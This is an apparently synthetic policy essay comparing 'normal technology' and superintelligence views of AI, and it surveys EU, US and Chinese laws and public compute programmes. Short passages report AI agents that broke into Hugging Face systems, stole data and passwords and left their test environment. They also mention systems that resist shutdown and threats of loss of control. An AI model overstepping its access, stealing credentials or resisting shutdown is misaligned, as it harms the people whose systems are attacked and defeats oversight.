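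In *Radical Optionality*, the lawyers Winter and Bullock (2026) find the argument from catastrophic harm sound in theory but doubt that it shows what governments should do. They argue that if democracies restrict AI, authoritarian states will probably keep developing it. AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, in which case delaying it could be the irreversible mistake. Restrictions can also cause deaths even without a catastrophe. Winter and Bullock think overregulation of nuclear power, for example, has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution.

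Those deaths are irreversible too, but the society that suffered them can still change its policy, which it could not do after losing control of AI. Winter and Bullock's other points are harder to answer. The argument from irreversibility also applies to restrictions, because an authority strong enough to stop all AI development, or a company with a legal monopoly on it, might be very hard to remove. The argument therefore best supports limits that are easy to undo.

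Another dispute is over how much a restriction can achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if nonproliferation gains only a few months, governments should put resilience first. But defenders may need those months. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in software that thousands of organisations use, and that every three months the organisations repair half of the systems still vulnerable. If the developer delays release by six months, only a quarter of the systems will be vulnerable when attackers get the model. If the organisations take two years to repair half, 84 per cent will still be vulnerable. Delay does little without money and staff for repairs, which protect far more people if they are made before attackers get the model. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, saying that testing before release could give defenders more time.

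Fast progress would be a greater problem for resilience. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will probably start to improve itself within 2 to 10 years. It argues that the resulting models would be so capable that any claim about what AI cannot do would become irrelevant. Many hospitals and power grids could be repaired in ten years, but not in two.

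Narayanan and Kapoor explain why preparation may be late. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the president can impose a restriction alone. They think that accumulated vetoes and procedures have made the US government bad at the work resilience requires, and they conclude that it should get better at ordinary policymaking. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years could agree that the government has this weakness and still prefer the restriction, because reform would take too long.

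### Caps, bans and deterrence

People who hold the superintelligence view have proposed several ways to stop or slow development. Aguirre wants compute caps, which would limit how capable a system becomes in training and how fast it operates afterwards. Security features built into the chips, like those in modern phones, would help enforce the caps. He also proposes strict liability, under which developers of the most dangerous systems would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt, which would give companies a reason to build those instead.

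Better algorithms steadily reduce the hardware needed for a given capability, so regulators would have to keep tightening a compute cap. A threshold in dollars can become outdated even faster. California's 2024 bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying one of the world's best systems. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it shows why Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update such definitions.

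Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove that a developer was careless, but they must still show that its system caused the harm. Liability also deters a company only up to the value of its assets, because a disaster that costs a thousand times what the company is worth leaves shareholders no worse off than an ordinary bankruptcy. Compulsory insurance could help with large accidents but would do little about the risk of human extinction.

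Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants an international treaty to ban superintelligence. A reply in Persuasion argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it. For example, AI might help someone design a deadly virus, but it might also help develop a vaccine against every such virus. A ban could deprive people of the tools they need to survive. This is a good objection to banning all advanced AI, but Miotti wants to ban only superintelligence, and a treaty could allow powerful systems for medical research.

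The reply also argues that self-improvement must end, since almost every real process eventually reaches a steady state. That is probably true, but it does not show whether improvement would end before or after AI had far surpassed people. The reply still supports developing independent expertise to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems, so some people who consider superintelligence a fantasy also support approval before release.

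The scenario *AI 2040*, a continuation of *AI 2027*, recommends an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* objects to the scenario's economics, in which output grows by 50 per cent in 2032 and by an average of 100 per cent a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12 per cent. These numbers are hard to believe, but whether the agreement is a good idea is a separate question. The numbers do show that delaying superintelligence need not mean slow change, since an economy that doubled every year would alter society faster than any technology in history.

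Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on threats instead of a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with attacks on its data centres. The threat of sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, should deter each state from trying to reach superintelligence alone. They also propose nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and investment in their own country's chips and military.

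The strategy needs no trust between rivals, which is its main advantage over a treaty. But a state has to recognise what it is trying to deter. Self-improving research would be harder to recognise than a missile launch, because it could look like ordinary progress for a long time, even to outsiders with good data. A state might therefore strike too late, or attack a harmless project in a country with nuclear weapons. Inspections would reduce this danger, but they would require some of the cooperation that the strategy was meant to do without.

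### Preparing powers and pacing development

Winter and Bullock want governments to acquire the information, staff and legal powers they would need to regulate AI well later, rather than restrict it heavily now or leave it alone. They argue that trying to anticipate a technology in detail usually fails, and cite a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. But hiring experts and setting up secure ways to test models takes years, so a government that waits for proof of danger will probably be too late.

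Most of the early steps require little effort. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government an email every few months. They also want audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies, protection for employees who report serious dangers even when no one has broken a law, and "if-then" rules, which take effect only after a specified event. Such a rule might require a developer whose model can attack a company network without help to give defenders access three months before anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to be ready to change course but do not say what should prompt the change, which if-then rules would specify.

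Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation. They say the stakes would justify a measure's cost many times over even if it had only a 5 per cent chance of helping. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of expected-value reasoning. Governments also cannot use it to choose between measures when experts and political attention are scarce.

Governments can also abuse powers prepared for an emergency. In February 2026 the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which threatened legal trouble for military contractors that used its models. Fukuyama attributes the decision to politics rather than security. Clear legal limits and court review would reduce this danger but make the powers slower to use.

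A few months later, in September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the leading AI companies to improve their models more slowly. According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported him, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and the Trump administration pushed back. The news agency ANI (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, lists Amodei's three steps as placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Altman promised to match that.

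As his title suggests, Goertzel expects the slowdown to fail. It might, because every company would benefit from a general slowdown but would gain even more by continuing while its rivals slowed. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products could also break antitrust law. Winter and Bullock suggest guidance that would let companies share safety information, but a joint limit on development goes much further and would probably need legislation. The evaluators would be useful even if nobody slowed down, because they could see records that companies do not publish.

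### Refusing AI

Nearly all these proposals concern how to develop or use AI safely. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Audrey Watters (2026), a critic of educational technology, asks why people should accept AI at all. She thinks warnings of superintelligence exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. But she objects to calling AI normal, because the word suggests that technology moves inevitably in one direction, which people then call progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that corporate and military interests shaped the automation of American industry after the Second World War. In her view, people have been told for a century that they must surrender to computers, but they can still refuse.

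Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future, but they mostly treat slow diffusion as an obstacle for governments to overcome with training, open data and a more reliable power grid. They warn public agencies against moving too fast, citing a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law, but they say much more about how an institution should adopt AI than about when it should decline to. Watters has identified a real gap, but calling AI "normal" need not cause it, since governments have banned normal technologies such as asbestos and leaded petrol.

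A school can refuse AI without deciding whether superintelligence is possible. Refusing protects pupils from a bad product, but it does not protect the school's computers from an attack by someone else's AI, so it does not replace the other policies.

### Measures that help under both views

The table compares the main proposals under each forecast.

| Measure | If AI remains a normal technology | If superintelligence is near |
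|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, audits, whistleblower protection | Expose faults and careless companies | Could expose dangerous systems in laboratories, if the rules cover development |
| Government experts and testing | Improve ordinary regulation | Make it possible to notice danger and enforce limits |
| Repairing vulnerable computers, screening orders for synthetic DNA | Reduce crime and accidents | Make an attack harder but may not stop it |
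| Short delay before release | Costs some sales and gives defenders time | Does little about danger inside the laboratory |
| Open release of models | Encourages competition and research | Spreads dangerous abilities permanently |
| Compute caps or a ban | Sacrifice benefits and may concentrate power | May be the only measures that gain enough time |

The policies in the first three rows make sense under either view. A short delay also does reasonably well, provided that defenders use the time and the law limits how long it lasts. The forecasts matter most for open models and for caps or bans, where a policy that is right under one forecast could do great harm under the other. An if-then rule narrows that disagreement by letting people argue in advance about what evidence would justify a restriction. But it works only if the evidence appears, and reaches the government, before it is too late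 to act.

People on both sides wanted transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but when Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they had yet to see concrete federal action on any of these. They blame this on the government's weakness at ordinary policymaking. That weakness would also hamper the stricter proposals, since a government that cannot require an audit is unlikely to run a licensing system well or keep a compute cap up to date.

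## What laws and national strategies do

Governments have had to write AI laws while experts disagree about what AI will become. These laws regulate how people use AI, the models themselves, and the companies that build them. Suppose an employer buys software that uses a large language model to rank job applicants. A rule about uses would require the employer and the software's supplier to check the rankings for bias. A rule about models would require the developer to test the language model for dangerous abilities, whether or not anyone uses it to rank applicants. A rule about companies would require the developer to publish a safety plan or protect staff who report problems, whatever it is building.

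Rules about how AI is used fit the normal-technology view best. Societies regulated electricity this way, with separate standards for hospital wiring and toasters. Rules about AI models make more sense if a system can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it. Rules about AI companies suit either view, since governments already supervise banks and airlines as companies, and an AI laboratory can do harm with a system it never sells.

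### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, dealt almost entirely with uses of AI. Legislators added most of the rules for models after ChatGPT appeared, and the final law of 2024 covers both.

The EU AI Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. It classes others as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, policing and the safety parts of medical devices and lifts. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, use suitable data and make human oversight possible. These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for products such as lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow national authorities. Systems already on the market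 by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so a private employer could use a recruitment tool put on the market in November 2027 for years without it ever having to comply.

The same amendment added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a supplier breaks the law if producing such material is the system's purpose, or if it is a foreseeable result of the system's design and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Being capable of producing it is not enough. The ban therefore covers general-purpose image tools, but it still concerns a particular use.

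The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many different tasks. Since August 2025, their developers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, but a developer can argue that a model above this threshold doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can add models below it.

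Engineers estimate the training total with a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so it falls under the heavier rules.

This differs from the usual way of regulating a general-purpose technology because the duties depend on how the developer made the model rather than on how people use it. EU chemicals law is a partial precedent. It requires more safety data from companies that make more of a substance, but that quantity roughly tracks how many people will come into contact with it. Training compute is meant to track a model's ability, so a model above the threshold carries the heavier duties even if it has few users. The Act's preamble gives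 examples of systemic risk that include help with making weapons, models that copy themselves and loss of human control, which are among the dangers emphasised by people who expect superintelligence. However, a developer whose model crosses the threshold only has to test and report, and does not need permission to continue.

In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Just before the powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information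 on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

The Commission later questioned Anthropic and OpenAI about their agents' break-ins, which exposed a gap in how the law covers models still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

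### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the European threshold, so the 400-billion-parameter model above would fall under the EU's heavier rules but not under California's law. Covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not punish employees who report catastrophic dangers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally.

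The part about internal use matters because the model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release. But the law counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Agents that steal data and passwords, as OpenAI's did, would not meet that definition.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. But New York will give developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in its financial regulator will oversee them.

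Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed similar thresholds in HB 286. A House committee passed the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate after the White House told the majority leader there that it was "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it, according to Keith (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

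Colorado's 2024 act, the best-known American law on uses of AI, covered decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a version based mainly on notices to the public. The new version removed many testing requirements, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

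Lawmakers in both Colorado and the EU have weakened or postponed their main rules about how AI is used, while the rules for the largest developers have mostly gone ahead. The likely reason is that rules about uses such as hiring or lending burden thousands of ordinary businesses, while rules for frontier models burden a handful of very rich companies. Superintelligence probably has little to do with it. Still, most firms do not yet have to obey the rules about uses, which best fit the normal-technology view.

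The state laws also face federal opposition. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funding. No federal statute has overridden the state laws.

### Capability from outside the model

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that a model's abilities come mainly from its training. *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is becoming less true and describes three ways to make a finished model more capable.

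One way to improve a model's answers without more training is to let it compute for longer when it responds. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, matched OpenAI's larger reasoning model o3-mini by generating many attempts and repeatedly combining them. Qwen3-4B has about 4 billion parameters, so by the formula above, even training it on 40 trillion tokens would take about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

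Better software around the model can also help. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a debugger and a tool for browsing code, and became the first system of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw. A method like this costs far less than training a model, and once someone publishes it, anyone can copy it.

The third way is to combine the model with something its developer lacks, such as a government's classified data on weapons. Goemans and colleagues admit that outsiders can hardly estimate this effect, but it matters only for the few organisations that hold such assets.

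Most of the people who wrote the paper work for Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how governments regulate models. But they want to add to the rules on models, not repeal them. They want developers to assess what someone could get a model to do with a given budget and amount of time, and to keep monitoring models after release. They also consider rules for systems built on models, AI agents, cloud providers and the companies that develop models.

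A compute threshold is still a reasonable way to find the first model with a new dangerous ability, because longer computation and better software also help the largest models. Goemans and colleagues say that elaborate systems can gain more from a better model. However, a threshold is a poor way to keep that ability scarce, because smaller models acquire it later without crossing the threshold.

Regulators need to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve, just as they would a compute cap. But they also have a reason to raise it, because as chips become cheaper, more developers will train models above 10^25 FLOP that are ordinary for their time.

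A revenue test ages better in one respect, because it applies whatever methods a company uses. But a start-up that spent billions of investors' dollars on research and sold nothing would escape California's heaviest duties, however capable its models were.

### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2026. The main bills on powerful models differ in what they cover and how strict they are.

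| Bill | What it covers | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and models trained with at least 10^25 operations | Ban the first and pause development of the second until a new department has written safety rules |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Require testing by the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing |
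| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Require audits and incident reports, and allow emergency suspensions |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earn at least $500 million a year | Require a way to shut them down and let the government order it |
| American AI Security Act | Powerful models the Commerce Department would define | Require a review of up to 60 days by the National Security Agency before release |

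The first two are the furthest from ordinary technology policy. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the ban bill had gone to committees in both chambers and that developers could not train or modify covered systems during the pause. Senator Josh Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act has been in committee since September 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

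Descriptions of the ban bill differ on what it would ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, includes in its definition systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Standard describes the House bill as covering AI that surpasses people in most fields. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists abilities such as speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without permission and continuing to run when someone tries to shut the system down. All three are meant to describe superintelligence, but they would have very different effects. Some existing models might already match people on a broad range of tasks, and agents showed in July that they could enter secured systems. A ban on AI that surpasses people in most fields might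 not cover any existing system.

The AI Kill Switch Act shows how hard it is to write a rule in response to a single accident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The incident would therefore probably fall outside it. The FRONTIER Act would come closer to covering the attack, because the commerce secretary could suspend a company's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, who helped write the act, is also adding audits of recursive self-improvement. These audits would address the possibility that progress accelerates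 inside a laboratory while the rest of the economy looks normal.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from adding their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though she had not released the full text by late November.

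Any bill that has not passed will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so a strict law would need either many Republican votes or the signature of President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight.

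### Voluntary federal measures

Trump's measures have been mostly voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a June 2026 executive order under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order does not authorise compulsory licences, but the Commerce Department's permission for Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to selected partners looked much like a compulsory licence in practice.

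In September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Despite its name, the accord resembles corporate accounting controls more than a plan for containing a superhuman machine. Nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

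Companies' earlier promises are a reason to doubt the accord, which does not remove the pressure to keep up with competitors. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if their models outgrew their safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional version of that pledge and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

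### AGI in America, diffusion in China

Many people argue that the United States is racing to build AGI while China concentrates on putting AI to use. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* makes a careful version of this argument. Americans tend to judge the contest by benchmark scores, the size of data centres and the time left until AGI. Perhaps the most influential view in Chinese policy is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that will mainly benefit those who find good uses for it. If Ding is right about how great powers rise, China has chosen the better strategy.

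China's main policy documents fit this account. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through science, industry, public services and government, and does not mention the United States. It sets adoption targets of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A plan for manufacturing sets targets of 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects by 2027. The city of Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan for releasing an open model and 5 million for a product with uses in manufacturing or heavy industry.

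The targets are easier to meet than they sound because the percentages in the State Council's text refer to the use of smart devices and AI agents, not the share of work done with them. American surveys show that these two measures can differ widely. American Affairs also notes that Chinese officials are promoted for visible achievements during their time in a post, which gives them a reason to count installations whether or not anyone benefits.

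The documents also do not prove that China's leaders have dismissed AGI. China's current five-year plan also calls for breakthroughs in the basic theory of AI, and the heads of the Chinese developers Moonshot and Zhipu say AGI is their goal. American Affairs concludes that the central government has not settled on one approach. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) found little public evidence that Beijing saw an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat, but mentioned the possibility of a secret effort. American export controls make the leaders' views harder to infer, because a country short of advanced chips would have good reason to emphasise applications whatever its leaders believed about AGI.

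The claim about the United States is weaker when applied to its government. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes AI as a race to win and proposes faster approval for data centres and power supplies. But it also identifies slow adoption by large organisations as a bottleneck and recommends settings where firms can try AI under relaxed rules. Much of the plan makes sense whether or not AGI is the goal. The federal government has nothing like China's AI Plus, which sets targets for the whole economy and has local officials competing to meet them.

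Webster says a government that believed in an imminent race to AGI should hoard advanced chips and restrict China's access. In December 2025 the Trump administration instead agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia had lobbied for months, so the decision may reflect its influence more than anyone's forecast. Either way, a government would not have allowed these sales if it thought the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world permanently. In November, Commerce moved to close a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips abroad, and leaders of both parties in the House supported tighter limits.

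Private companies do most of the work towards AGI in the United States. Webster estimates that American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024, compared with $3.3 billion of federal spending on AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The government has helped companies by making data centres easier to build and opposing some state laws, but it has mostly let them choose what they build.

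## Public compute programmes and their present conditions

Governments have more say over what people build with AI when they pay for the computing. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the social effects of AI, uses "public compute" for any government-funded scheme that gives particular groups access to computing power. Such schemes are decades old. Governments bought many of the first supercomputers, mainly for defence and scientific research, including weather forecasts and simulations of nuclear weapons. They now pay for AI computing because the chips cost more than most universities and small companies can afford.

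### What governments pay for

Suppose a university team wants to train a model that finds tumours in medical scans. A government could help in several ways, each giving it a different degree of control over what the team does.

A government could pay for a supercomputer and have a public body run it. The UK's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, and the EU and 32 countries share the cost of supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. The operator decides which teams get accounts and can close an account if a team starts doing something else. But the government has to choose hardware years in advance. The UK built ARCHER2, an earlier national supercomputer, entirely from general-purpose processors, which suit many scientific simulations but not AI. Some people now think that was the wrong choice.

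The government could instead allocate research time on many machines, including some that companies own, as the US does through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). NAIRR combines federal supercomputers with capacity that companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia donate, and researchers apply for a share. According to Davies and Vipra, the federal government put $30 million into the pilot programme and companies put in $80 million. Companies therefore also set some of the rules. Each resource may have its own eligibility requirements, according to the call for proposals in the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*.

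With a voucher or subsidy, the team buys computing from a commercial supplier and the government pays part of the bill. Chinese cities offer AI start-ups vouchers that cut the price by 40 to 50 per cent, so the same budget buys 1.7 to 2 times as much. CloudBank, an American scheme, received a five-year, $20 million federal grant to help about 500 research projects a year use commercial clouds, according to Biz New Orleans' *National Science Foundation Expands Access to the Cloud*. That is about $8,000 per project. Vouchers spare the government from choosing hardware, but they don't increase the supply of chips. When chips are scarce, voucher holders partly outbid other customers, and suppliers can keep some of the subsidy by charging more. Davies and Vipra warn that such schemes may simply subsidise the largest cloud companies.

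Finally, the government could help a company build a data centre by promising to buy computing time there, guaranteeing the company's loans or reducing its taxes. Virginia, for example, exempts data centres from sales tax on their equipment if the owners invest a minimum amount and create a minimum number of jobs. Neither condition concerns the AI run there. The tumour researchers might rent computers in such a data centre without knowing that the state had helped to pay for them.

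A government has less influence over compute users when it funds them less directly. A supercomputer's operator deals with every research team, while a tax office deals only with the data centre's owner. Yet the indirect support can be larger. An exemption from a 5 per cent tax on $10 billion of equipment is worth $500 million, far more than most research programmes receive, and may come with no conditions about AI.

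### Six programmes compared

The table compares six programmes. The entries for the UK and India come from *Computing Commons* and an earlier briefing, *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024), so they describe those schemes as they stood in 2024 and early 2025. The EuroHPC budget and the estimate of NAIRR's size come from *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025).

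| Programme | Size and cost | Eligible users | Stated purpose | Binding conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (US) | Equivalent to about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2025; $35 million over five years for a new operations centre | US researchers and educators, non-profits, public bodies, small firms with federal grants | Wider access to AI research | Progress reports; open results, though later wording is softer |
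| CalCompute (California) | Not yet built | Undecided | AI that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable | None yet for users |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | Several supercomputers, including Isambard-AI | Mainly academics, with some industry partners | Scientific research and AI innovation | Selection on research merit; requirements vary by project |
| EuroHPC and its AI factories (EU) | About €7 billion for 2021 to 2027; 19 AI factories | Researchers, public bodies and companies in participating countries | World-class supercomputing; AI in strategic sectors | Companies must publish results from free research access |
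| AI gigafactories (EU) | Up to seven sites; up to €10 billion of public money | Companies, universities and public authorities | Technological sovereignty | Builders must install a minimum number of advanced processors |
| IndiaAI Mission | 45.7 billion rupees (about £420 million) over five years | Companies, universities, non-profits and public bodies | A stronger domestic AI industry | No resale of subsidised compute |

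NAIRR is the most firmly established of the programmes aimed specifically at AI research. Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot began in January 2024, was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming a permanent part of the research infrastructure of the US National Science Foundation (NSF). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the NSF awarded $35 million to the San Diego Supercomputer Center in September 2026. The money pays for coordination, training, user support and a national web portal, but not for the computing itself, which comes from elsewhere.

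California has created CalCompute in law but has not built it. The programme was established by SB 53, which also contains the state's safety duties for AI developers. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, sets up a consortium of 14 people from universities, trade unions, public-interest groups and the technology field. They must design a "fully owned and hosted" cloud platform, preferably within the University of California, and recommend who may use it and for what. Their report is due on 1 January 2027, but the whole section, including that deadline, takes effect only once the legislature provides money. The campaign group California Compute said in May 2026 that the legislature had provided none. The State of California's official list, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed no report in August.

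The gigafactories are the most expensive item in the table, and none has been built. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that EuroHPC and participating countries will jointly buy computing time from the winning consortia. Bidding closed on 12 November 2026. The organisers expect to choose winners by early 2027, and each site must open within 18 months of its contract being signed.

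Officials hope that €10 billion of public money will attract at least €20 billion of private investment, for a headline total of €30 billion. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, puts the amount committed at about €1 billion. That figure appears to be the maximum EU funding for the first phase, in which up to four smaller projects can each receive €100 million and up to three larger ones €200 million each. The second phase could add €400 million for each smaller project and €800 million for each larger one, a further €4 billion in all. National governments would match the EU's share, bringing the public total to €10 billion. Most of the public money therefore depends on a second phase that may not happen in full.

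In 2024 the British government dropped a supercomputer that would have cost about £900 million, then renewed its commitment to public compute after protests from researchers and industry. Smaller purchases have gone ahead. ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research* reports that the country's main research funder is spending £76 million on four university systems, separate from the AI Research Resource, with staff and support until 2031.

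India first planned a single cluster of 10,000 AI chips, run jointly with private companies, but then chose to subsidise purchases from approved suppliers. Buyers can pick the chips that suit them, but the rules for becoming a supplier favour large companies. Some of Davies and Vipra's interviewees worried that a government that subsidises purchases this way could become an unnecessary middleman between large domestic AI companies and large foreign suppliers.

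### Stated purposes and real obligations

Nearly every programme has an admirable purpose, but that purpose may not require anyone to do anything. The relevant documents are the announcement, the law that creates the programme, the criteria for choosing projects and the terms that users accept.

The announcement of the gigafactories is an example of a stated purpose that appears to add few obligations. The European Commission said that technologies developed there would meet EU standards on data protection, safety, security and ethics (Avcioglu, 2026, *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*). But a company that sells AI in Europe already has to obey EU law, whoever owns the computers it used. The statement would add an obligation only if the contracts required more than the law does. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* describes requirements about size. For instance,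 a smaller project must start with at least as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful AI factory and later triple its capacity.

American announcements have the same limitation. The deputy director of the San Diego centre told Bruch that NAIRR's new operations would be aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The alignment may influence which partners the centre works with, but it doesn't by itself change what researchers must do in return for computing time.

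A purpose in a statute is stronger, although it may bind someone other than the user. California's consortium has a legal duty to design CalCompute so that it advances safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable AI. A start-up that later trained a model there would be bound by those aims only if the eventual rules for users turned them into specific requirements, such as a safety test before release.

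Selection criteria have a more direct effect. When the NAIRR Pilot first invited proposals in 2024, it favoured research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, such as testing models, controlling bias and defending against attacks. Reviewers judged how well each proposal fitted that theme, along with the team's experience and need for computing. A later call added subjects including cancer treatment, farming, water supplies and manufacturing, and extended projects from six months to twelve. The criteria determine only who receives computing time, so a team that won it by promising to reduce bias in a model could fail to do so without breaking any rule.

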